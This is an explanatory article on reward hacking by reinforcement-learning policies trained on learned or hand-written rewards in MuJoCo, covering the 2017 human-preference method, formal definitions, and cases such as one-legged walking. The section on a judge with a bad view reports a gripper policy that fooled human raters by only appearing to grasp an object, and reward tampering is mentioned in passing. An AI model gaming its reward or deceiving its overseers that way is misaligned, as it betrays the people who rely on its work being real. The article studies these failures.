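# Reward hacking of learned reward models in simulated locomotion (MuJoCo)

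## How is a walking robot trained from human comparisons?

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. Researchers have studied it in simulated walking robots, which are jointed bodies in a physics engine. A neural network learns by trial and error to drive the robot's joints, guided by a score. That score can come from a hand-written formula or from a second neural network, trained on people's choices between short videos to rate movement. A robot trained this second way may earn a high score while moving in a way those same people would reject.

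### MuJoCo and its bodies

Most of this work uses the physics engine MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. It computes how a jointed body moves under the forces at its joints and what happens when the body touches the ground. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft and finds the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem. Roboti LLC first developed the engine. Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021, made it free, and released the source code in May 2022.

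Four bodies matter most here. Hopper is a torso on a single leg, and it moves only in a vertical plane. Walker2D has the same build with a second leg. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running animal with one back leg and one front leg. Ant has four legs, moves in three dimensions and stands 75 centimetres tall. The figures below come from the *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant* pages in the current documentation (version 5 of each task) from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks.

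| Body | Joint torques it controls | Numbers it observes | Hand-written reward at each step | An episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × sum of squared torques | the torso sinks to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians |
| Walker2D | 6 | 17 | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × sum of squared torques | the torso leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 m or tilts by 1 radian |
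| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | forward speed − 0.1 × sum of squared torques | never |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × sum of squared torques − a cost for hard contacts | the torso leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 m |

The observed numbers are the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and the speeds at which all of these change. By default, they exclude the body's position along the track. Ant's list is long because 78 of its 105 numbers are contact forces, and the other 27 describe posture and motion. The 1 in three of the formulas is a bonus for each step in which the body stays upright, which the documentation calls "healthy". An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a Hopper that stands still throughout collects about 1,000 points.

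These formulas all reward forward speed and subtract a small penalty for effort. None of them specifies a gait, so the learning algorithm has to find one.

Version 5 is newer than the 2017 experiments and differs from earlier versions in some of its rewards and physics. In earlier versions, Hopper, Walker2D and Ant received the health bonus even in steps when they were unhealthy, and in versions 2 to 4 one of Walker2D's feet had about half the friction of the other. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview, training performance differs between versions 4 and 5, with HalfCheetah among the exceptions. Comparing raw scores from papers of different years is therefore unreliable.

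### Learning from a reward

These bodies learn to move through reinforcement learning. At every step, a neural network called the policy takes in the observed numbers and outputs one torque for each joint. The simulator applies the torques to the body and returns a single number, the reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and researchers often discount it so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A new policy has random weights, so the body twitches and falls over. The training algorithm runs the policy many times, estimates which torques led to a higher return than usual, and changes the weights to make those torques more likely. After millions of steps, the body can run fluently. The rewards are the algorithm's only information about the task, so if it finds an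 odd movement that brings a higher return than running, it will change the weights to make that movement more likely.

The true reward represents what the designer wants. In experiments, it is usually the benchmark's own reward formula, which researchers hide from the policy and use to measure its performance. A proxy reward is any reward the policy trains on instead, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it.

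### The training loop of 2017

Many movements are harder to put into a formula than forward speed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method described here, uses the backflip as its example. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that would make Hopper do one. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grows a little with torso height, the work done by the joints, and backward drift. Hopper did flip when trained on this reward, but much less elegantly than when trained on human judgements. The method relies on people being able to tell a good backflip from a bad one, even if they could never write the formula.

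Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Alongside the policy, they trained a reward model, a small network with two layers of 64 units each. It takes the observation and the torques at one step and outputs one number, the learned reward. It was trained to assign rewards that explain which of two clips a person preferred.

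The loop starts with an untrained policy that moves the body at random while the program records the result. For the robotics tasks, the researchers took a quarter of their comparisons (175 of 700) from this stage.

The program cuts clips of one and a half seconds (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the body) from the recordings and shows a person two of them. The clips generally begin from different positions, so the rater seldom compares two attempts at the same manoeuvre. The rater chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. Most raters were contractors who were given one or two sentences of instruction on each task and knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, so 700 answers would take between 35 minutes and an hour.

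The next step is to fit the reward model to all the answers so far, using the formula in the section below. The policy then trains on the learned reward as it would on a hand-written one. Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single update may change the policy. They also added a small bonus to the reward for keeping some randomness in the policy's torques, because the learned reward keeps changing and a policy that settles too early on one way of moving has trouble adapting.

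The program then cuts new clips from the improved policy's movements, and people compare those too. In practice, the parts run simultaneously, with clips going to the raters, their answers to the reward model, and its rewards to the policy. The program requests comparisons less often as training goes on, reaching half the initial rate after two million time steps. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the longer preprint of the same work, explains this schedule as a compromise between having a decent reward model from the start and keeping it accurate as the policy reaches new states.

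Online queries are comparisons collected throughout training on the policy's latest behaviour. They matter a good deal for reward hacking because a rater can object to a strange movement only after the policy has made it. The researchers got poor results when they collected every comparison at the start.

### From choices to rewards

A rater's answer says that one clip is better. It does not say by how much, or which moment in the clip made the difference. To get from such answers to a number for every time step, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the sum of the rewards within it:

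$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the torques at step $t$, $\hat r$ is the reward model, and $\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

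Suppose that the learned rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights so that such predictions agree with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_i \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big)$$

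The sum runs over all the comparisons. For comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $y_i$ records the actual answer. It is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the rater chose the second, and one half after a tie. In the example, a preference for the first clip adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. A preference for the second adds about 1.31, and fitting then changes the weights to bring the two sums closer together or reverse their order.

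Raters also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. With sums of 10 and 0, the formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would add about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The prediction for sums of 3 and 2 becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$. No answer can now have a predicted probability below 0.05, so a mistake can add at most about 3 to the loss.

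The formula uses only the sum of the rewards over each clip, so the comparisons do not directly settle which steps within a clip deserve the credit. The network has to learn that from many overlapping cases. The predictions also depend only on the difference between the two sums, so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction when the clips are of equal length. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and the researchers shifted and rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

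*B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the same formula and loss. The formula allows for random error, but the learner gets no information about a teacher's particular biases in the benchmark's experiments. *B-Pref* cautions that a wrong assumption about those biases can lead the learner to infer the teacher's preferences poorly.

A flexible network trained on a few hundred answers may also memorise them and learn little about movement. As one precaution, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random sample of the collected comparisons, drawn with replacement, so that some comparisons appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. They then put the three models' outputs on a common scale and used the average as the policy's reward.

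The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the rater's answer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

The other precaution was regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting every quirk in the data. For each model, the researchers held back a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A larger ratio would be a sign of memorising. Because the held-back comparisons come from the same pool of clips as the rest, this check cannot reveal errors about movements that no clip contains.

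### What the robots learned

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks. Four used the bodies described above. Of the other four, one used a swimmer, one used an arm that reaches for a target, and two involved balancing a pendulum on a cart.

The researchers first had to change the tasks, because the standard versions reveal part of the goal. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, the policy can learn that falling is bad without any reward. They replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the policy had to learn about from the comparisons. They also removed the penalty for large torques, reasoning that a person watching a video cannot see torques. The "true reward" in their results is thus the benchmark's formula with these changes.

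"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three sources of reward for each task. One policy learned from 700 comparisons by a person, others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a scripted teacher (a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward), and the last learned directly from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Each human curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs. The human comparisons were also collected differently across tasks. One of the researchers gave the answers for HalfCheetah and the reaching arm because time was short, and Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the schedule.

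With 700 labels, the method's average performance came close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable and varied more from run to run. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. The results suggest that the policies did not widely exploit the reward model, because the researchers scored them on the true reward, and such exploitation would have lowered the averages. But an average of five runs could still include an occasional bad one, and the greater variance is consistent with that.

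On Ant, training on human answers worked clearly better than training on scripted ones. The researchers attribute this to having asked raters to prefer an ant that stands upright, which helped guide the learning. The benchmark's formula also contains a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The comparison is between one human run and an average of five scripted runs, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. If the researchers' explanation is right, the raters and the scripted teacher judged by slightly different standards, and the difference helped the policy learn.

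With 1,400 scripted labels, the policies did slightly better on the true reward than policies trained directly on it. This is surprising because the scripted labels were based only on the true reward. The preprint suggests that the learned reward was better shaped: it assigns positive values to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the policy receives reward earlier. The published version adds two other possible explanations: a change in the relative scale of the rewards, and the bonus for randomness. If either is right, the advantage has little to do with learning from comparisons.

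The more famous results come from tasks that had no reward formula. Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. At one and a half seconds per clip, the rater watched at most 45 minutes of that experience. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which also took under an hour. The researchers made the comparisons for both behaviours themselves and, since no true reward existed, judged success by watching the videos.

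The researchers had asked for both behaviors, though either could look like a robot exploiting a bad reward. A cheetah on one leg would be a failure if the raters had wanted an ordinary run, so a viewer cannot tell from the video whether a gait is reward hacking without knowing what the designer wanted.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define it as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. For a walking robot, this means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does worse on the true reward. Typically, both rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising. The definition applies whether the proxy is a hand-written formula, a reward model learned from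 comparisons, or a reward that experimenters deliberately corrupted, but evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

Their mathematics concerns a stricter question, namely whether a given pair of rewards leaves any room for hacking. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under each of the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

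$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The two rewards differ on which policy is better. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen instead, it gets 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the proxy counted both the attic and the bedroom, it would be incomplete but harmless, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

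Harmless proxies of this sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that among all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward model trained on 700 comparisons is unlikely to meet that standard. Among a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

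Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even over policies that no training run would ever reach, and they stress that a hackable pair of rewards is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Their proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas the positions and torques of a MuJoCo body vary continuously. For simulated locomotion, the theorem means that we can't assume a learned reward is safe to optimise just because it is roughly right. Experiments are needed to find out whether training finds a harmful disagreement.

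*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes policies that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a loosely constrained environment. When the reward is flawed, the robot's behavior really does score well under the rules, and the remedy is to change the reward. In the other case, the reward may be reasonable, but the robot exploits a glitch, such as an error in how the simulator computes contact with the ground, and the remedy is to fix the simulator. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together make up the task.

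Exploiting a flawed reward also differs from reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that computes its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory where the reward is stored. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They credit Leike and co-authors (2018) with distinguishing it from reward gaming, in which the agent gets an inappropriately high reward without corrupting that process. They consider the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whose effects are visible in the state. The distinction is clearer for Hopper and similar simulated robots. The policy controls only a few joint torques, and no combination of them can rewrite the weights of a reward model outside the simulation. The policy can influence those weights only indirectly, through the clips of its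 movements that raters see.

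## Which unintended gaits have been found, and what was fooled?

A policy in these simulations can raise its score only by changing how the body moves, so any reward hacking is visible in the movement. The best-documented odd gaits come from hand-written rewards. The best-known case of reward hacking with human comparisons involved a robot gripper, which has no legs. When researchers train walking robots on learned rewards, they tend to publish the scores without describing the movement.

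### Walking on one leg

The clearest case comes from *PEBBLE* (2021), which presents a method for learning from fewer human comparisons. *PEBBLE* used the Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of MuJoCo tasks with hand-written rewards. A policy trained on the suite's reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. When trained from 200 human comparisons instead, the Walker used both legs, a gait the paper describes as more natural.

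The fault lay in the reward formula, which already gave the one-legged walk the maximum score, so a two-legged walk could not have scored higher. Longer training or a better algorithm would therefore not have brought the other leg into use. The formula would have been adequate for someone who only needed the torso to travel forward, but the researchers wanted a walk like a person's.

The correction is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the human trainers wrote the paper, knew which gait they were hoping for, and present the two gaits as pictures side by side. Still, the feedback required little viewing, since each clip lasted one second and 200 comparisons amount to less than seven minutes of video.

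Hand-written rewards still have gaps of this kind. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated humanoid that has to sit down on a chair. The benchmark's formula gives a high reward when the robot is close to the chair. In 20 episodes from a policy trained on that formula, they found highly rewarded poses in which the humanoid sat on the chair's leg, leaned on the chair or perched on its edge. The highest rewards went to sitting stably and upright, so this humanoid, unlike the Walker, could still earn more by doing the task properly. But policies trained on the formula averaged only 512 out of a possible 1,000 points.

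### Running upside down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes a video of a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back. The reward was hand-written and given for forward velocity. Irpan offers a "best guess" at how the gait arose. Early in training, falling forward got more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to do it every time. It then found that one large push from that position produced a backflip, which got slightly more reward. Once the policy was landing on its back in every episode, shuffling along from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

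Irpan calls this a poor local optimum and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which he considers the rarer problem. At a local optimum, small changes to the policy bring no improvement, though a very different policy would earn more. An upright run would presumably have scored higher under the same formula, which would mean that the formula was good enough and the search failed to find the better gait.

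Scoring the odd gait and the intended gait with the same reward can tell the two problems apart. The learning algorithm is at fault if the intended gait earns more, and the reward is at fault otherwise. For the one-legged Walker, the reward is at fault, because the odd gait's score was already at the maximum. Irpan gives no return for the upside-down cheetah, so his diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) offers some indirect support. Its HalfCheetah variant labels being flipped onto the back an irreversible state, and only a reset puts the body upright again.

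HalfCheetah can stay on its back because its episodes never end early. For most of the other bodies, a fall ends the episode, so such gaits don't appear. *AI Finds A Way* describes how Batra and colleagues removed that cutoff for a simulated humanoid. They were searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that zero contact was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, while its feet hardly touched the ground.

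The search rewarded novelty, so a faulty speed reward isn't really to blame, and *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case as a weakness of the environment. The case is still relevant to learned rewards because the 2017 experiments also ran without the cutoff and relied on comparisons to teach what the cutoff normally enforces.

### A backflip written as a formula

The backflip reward in the 2017 post by OpenAI, which took two hours to write, is short enough to read term by term. With the entries of Hopper's observation written as symbols, it is

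$$r = -\omega \, \big(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p - 0.05\,v\big).$$

Here $\omega$ is the torso's rotation speed (negative for backward rotation), $h$ is its height, and $v$ is its forward speed. The quantity $p$ is the sum over the three joints of the torque command times the joint's speed, which is proportional to the mechanical power the joints deliver.

The factor $-\omega$ rewards backward spin. Since it multiplies everything else, a Hopper that jumps high without spinning earns nothing, and one that rolls forward normally earns a negative reward. Its product with the 1 in the brackets, added up over an episode, measures how far the torso has turned backwards. The height term favours spinning in the air over rolling on the ground. The power term favours joints that push in the direction they are already moving, as they do in a strong jump. The last term adds a small reward for drifting backwards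 during the flip.

Suppose the torso spins backwards at 5 radians per second, with no power and no drift. At a height of 1.2 metres the reward is $5 \times 1.36 = 6.8$, and at 0.8 metres it is $5 \times 1.24 = 6.2$. The extra 40 centimetres raises the reward by about 10%, as much as spinning 10% faster would. The formula has no term for landing upright or for pausing before the next flip. These missing terms may partly explain why the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from people, though OpenAI does not give a reason.

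This is a mild case. The researchers wanted a backflip and got one, but the formula missed the quality of the movement, which they judged by eye from two animations. Learning the flip from people now takes less human feedback, and *PEBBLE* taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) later reused the hand-written backflip reward as the true reward, with a scripted teacher using it to choose between clips. A reward model that reproduced this formula perfectly would also reproduce whatever was inelegant about it.

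### A judge with a bad view

OpenAI's 2017 post also contains the standard example of a policy that fooled a person. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and its reward came from human comparisons. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. This was a manipulation task rather than a locomotion task.

In this case the raters were fooled, and the reward model accurately learned their preferences. Raters watched from a single viewpoint, and in a flat image a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. They preferred those clips, the reward model learned to reward that position, and training moved the hand there. Fresh comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour would not have helped, because the new clips contained the same illusion. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which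 made it easier for the raters to estimate depth and notice when the hand was too close to the camera. The researchers write that this dealt with the problem, but they don't give success rates.

A reward model can make a similar mistake with no person involved. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed and pulled the upper drawer further open also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. The researchers also trained the same initial policy using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Success then rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.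 Only the reward differed, so the reward model probably caused the larger increase in wrong-drawer failures. The error carried over to a physical arm, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% of trials to 24%.

The remedies for the gripper and the drawer both changed the pictures. Luo, Xu and colleagues redrew each recorded attempt with the other drawers in their starting positions before Robometer scored it, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's record.

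Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah are less exposed to this trick because they move in a vertical plane, so a side camera captures the whole motion. Ant and the humanoids move in three dimensions, and their limbs can hide one another.

### Rewards from vision-language models

Some researchers have replaced human raters with vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, which can measure how well a picture matches a sentence. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used that match as the only reward for a MuJoCo humanoid learning poses rather than gaits, with phrases such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". People judged that it succeeded every time at five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never managed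 to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

It is unclear whether these failures are exploits. The researchers suspect that the humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg in the simulator because its feet are round. They also conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, the humanoid could collect nearly the full reward by standing normally, which would exploit the reward model. Showing this would require comparing the rewards for the two poses. CLIP was sensitive to the scene's appearance. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% once the researchers had also moved the camera.

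A single image also cannot show that the legs alternate, so a policy that maximises the match between each image and the word "running" should keep returning to whichever pose looks most like running. Luo, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid that has to run at 5 metres per second. Policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward averaged 648 points out of 1,000. When the researchers added CLIP's score to that reward, the average fell to 15. Their own method, which rates short videos from several angles, averaged 749. Each average covers three runs.

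The frozen pose explains only some of the results. It is consistent with adding CLIP's score lowering the return on three of four moving tasks and raising it for standing and balancing. But the return also fell on both sitting tasks, in one of them from 822 to 294, although sitting is a pose. The paper also doesn't describe the movement behind the 15 points, so the humanoid may have held a runner's pose or just fallen over.

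Camera position also affected their own method. When they filmed the running humanoid from one fixed side throughout training, the average return varied from 568 to 875 depending on the side.

| Body | Movement | Reward in training | What was fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (*PEBBLE*) | walks on one leg | hand-written | the formula |
| Humanoid (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) | sits on the chair's leg or edge | hand-written | the formula, though a proper seat earns more |
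| HalfCheetah (Irpan) | moves forward on its back | hand-written | probably nothing, as the search got stuck |
| Humanoid (*AI Finds A Way*) | slides on its hips | novelty, with the fall cutoff removed | the designers' assumption that walking needs feet |
| Hopper (OpenAI) | flips inelegantly | hand-written | the formula, mildly |
| Gripper (OpenAI) | hides the object behind its hand | learned from comparisons | the person |
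| Robot arm (Luo, Xu and colleagues) | opens the wrong drawer | learned visual reward model | the reward model |
| Humanoid (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) | repeats one running pose, on their account | hand-written plus CLIP | CLIP, if that account is right |

### Low scores without a described gait

A low score on the true reward is weaker evidence of an unintended gait than a description of the gait, since a policy may score badly because it has learned very little. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names vibrating joints and leaning postures as exploits in Hopper and Walker2D. For Hopper, it cites returns that drift during training with standard algorithms. Vibrating joints could cause this drift, but so could ordinary instability. The paper also takes a return of 110 to represent stable locomotion, which is puzzling because under the standard reward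 formula a Hopper collects about that much by standing still for 110 of its 1,000 steps.

When experimenters plant the flaw themselves, they know what to look for. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), for example, a HalfCheetah earns a false bonus for dipping its front tip while running fast.

Nobody knows in advance how a policy will exploit a learned reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports low returns for some HalfCheetah policies trained from scratch on a frozen learned reward, but a low return alone could come from a bad reward or from bad training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) also checks how the reward model scored the failed policy. In HalfCheetah with the smallest set of comparisons, the model predicted held-out comparisons well but scored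 the failed policy above an expert one, which points to the reward as the cause. With the largest set, the researchers attribute the poor performance mainly to the reinforcement learning and expect that more careful tuning would have fixed it.

The HalfCheetah result from the smallest set is good evidence that a learned locomotion reward favoured the wrong behaviour, but the scores do not show what the cheetah was doing. Project videos, theses and reproductions of the 2017 method may describe the behaviour more fully.

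## Why can a model that predicts comparisons well reward the wrong movement?

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the HalfCheetah reward model trained on the fewest comparisons predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on that reward model earned less than half of the expert's true return.

Reinforcement learning favors the movements with the highest learned reward, and nothing keeps those movements close to the clips used to train and test the model. The model can reward the wrong movement if the clips leave it out, if the raters don't see or judge what the designer cares about, if the model relies on irrelevant measurements, or if the formula linking rewards to choices is wrong.

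### Movements that no clip shows

Suppose the true reward at each step is the cheetah's forward speed, minus 5 if the cheetah is upside down, and every training clip shows an upright cheetah. A reward model that outputs only speed then matches the true reward at every step of every clip. It predicts the comparisons as well as the true reward could, and a held-out test on more upright clips would not reveal the missing penalty.

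| Gait | Speed | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upside down | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Over a 1,000-step episode, switching to the inverted gait raises a policy's learned return from 5,000 to 6,000 but lowers its true return from 5,000 to 1,000.

Many other models fit these clips equally well. For example, a model could output speed minus any number $c$ when the cheetah is upside down and still fit them. The right value is $c = 5$, and the model prefers the inverted gait whenever $c$ is below 1. Upright clips contain no information about $c$, so some other part of the training has to determine it. In a model this simple, a penalty on large weights would push $c$ to zero. A neural network has no single number $c$, and its output for an inverted torso depends on how it extends the pattern it learned from upright ones.

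A comparison between the two gaits would expose the error. Over clips of 15 steps, the learned rewards total 15 points more for the inverted gait, while the true rewards total 60 more for the upright gait. The model would predict the wrong answer with near certainty, and the rater's choice would add about 3 to the loss, the maximum for a single answer. But raters can only make that comparison if a policy turns the cheetah over while they are still answering. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) similarly attributes its poor results with comparisons collected only at the start to the fact that the states the policy visits change during training and the model captures only part of the true reward. Later comparisons also can't correct a learned reward once it is frozen.

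Coverage remains a problem for newer reward models. *Position* (2026) tested three of them on robot arms, measuring how often they ranked pairs of attempts correctly. Accuracy was 0.72–0.77 for picking up and placing objects but only 0.52–0.62 for using tools, where guessing would give 0.5. The models nevertheless predicted high rewards. *Position* attributes this to the models giving too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompany success in their training data, and penalising bad behaviour too little. It calls for training data that include bad behaviour. These are manipulation tasks, but a walking robot's reward model could have the same problem if its training clips contained few bad gaits.

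### What raters see and what they are asked

Even complete coverage would not help if the raters' answers did not reflect what the designer wants. The contractors in the 2017 experiments had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by events they could see. The instructions for the four main bodies were as follows.

| Body | First criterion | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | the joint nearest the pointy end moves to the right; moving left is worse than staying still | how high that joint is |
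| Walker | the joint where the three limbs meet moves to the right | how high that joint is |
| HalfCheetah | the robot moves to the right as fast as possible | none |
| Ant | the robot stands upright or, failing that, has its centre as high as possible | speed to the right |

The instructions don't mention the use of the legs, smoothness or effort. A rater who followed the HalfCheetah instruction exactly would prefer an upside-down cheetah at speed 6 to an upright one at speed 5. The rater's labels on clips of the inverted gait would therefore agree with a model that rewards speed alone. This is fine if the researcher's true reward is the benchmark's formula, which also rewards speed in any posture. But a researcher who wants an ordinary run would have to change the instructions, because more clips or a better network would not help.

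For Ant, the instruction to raters was stricter than the benchmark's reward formula. The formula's health bonus depends only on torso height, so an overturned ant can collect it as long as its torso stays at least 0.2 metres up. A rater would see that the ant was on its back. This difference may have contributed to Ant's better results with human answers.

Clip length also limits what a rater can judge. The 2017 clips covered only 1.5% to 6% of a 1,000-step episode. The researchers chose this length to save the raters' time. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in even very short clips, but beyond a certain length, their viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, and comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips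 on the robot tasks.

A short clip can make a bad movement look good. A Hopper that throws itself forward may cover more ground in a second and a half than one that hops steadily. If the clip ends before the fall, a rater following the instructions should prefer the throw, because they must ignore anything outside the clip. With online queries, another clip may show the fall, and the reward model must then learn which earlier movements led to it.

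*PrefMoE* (2026) describes the same difficulty in D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, where a burst of joint speed can look rewarding yet precede a fall. It argues that a reward model that scores one step at a time cannot capture whether a whole clip shows controlled movement. Its own reward model scores each step in the context of the clip, and outperformed step-by-step models on the locomotion recordings. On one set of Walker2D recordings, a policy trained with this model scored higher than one trained on the true reward. The model may have learned something useful about movement, but its reward may also just have been easier to train on.

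Raters also cannot see torques, and the missing torque penalty matters more for some bodies than others. Torque commands run from −1 to 1, so by the current formulas, the penalty for full effort at every joint is 0.003 points per step for Hopper, 0.6 for HalfCheetah and 4 for Ant. The penalty hardly matters for Hopper, but for Ant it can outweigh the reward for moving at several metres per second. Removing it made the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning fairer, but nobody could tell from the 2017 scores whether a policy wasted effort. A designer who cares about effort, perhaps because a real motor would overheat, would need another way to measure it.

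The reward model received the torques as inputs, but the raters whose comparisons it learned from never saw them. Clips of faster movement probably contain larger torques, so a model trained on them could learn to reward torque even though the raters were judging speed.

### Features that merely accompany the reward

This kind of mistake is called causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the reward in the training data but does not produce it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied it mainly in three tasks without locomotion. In Reacher, a two-jointed MuJoCo arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. An additional experiment used HalfCheetah, the only body in the study that walks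 or runs.

In every case, the reward was learned from comparisons judged by a scripted teacher. The researchers recorded an expert policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, so the recordings varied widely in quality. Comparing every pair among 324 recordings gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies on both rewards. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the policy trained on the learned reward first and the policy trained on the true reward second.

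| Task and number of comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 52,326 | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding, 52,326 | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
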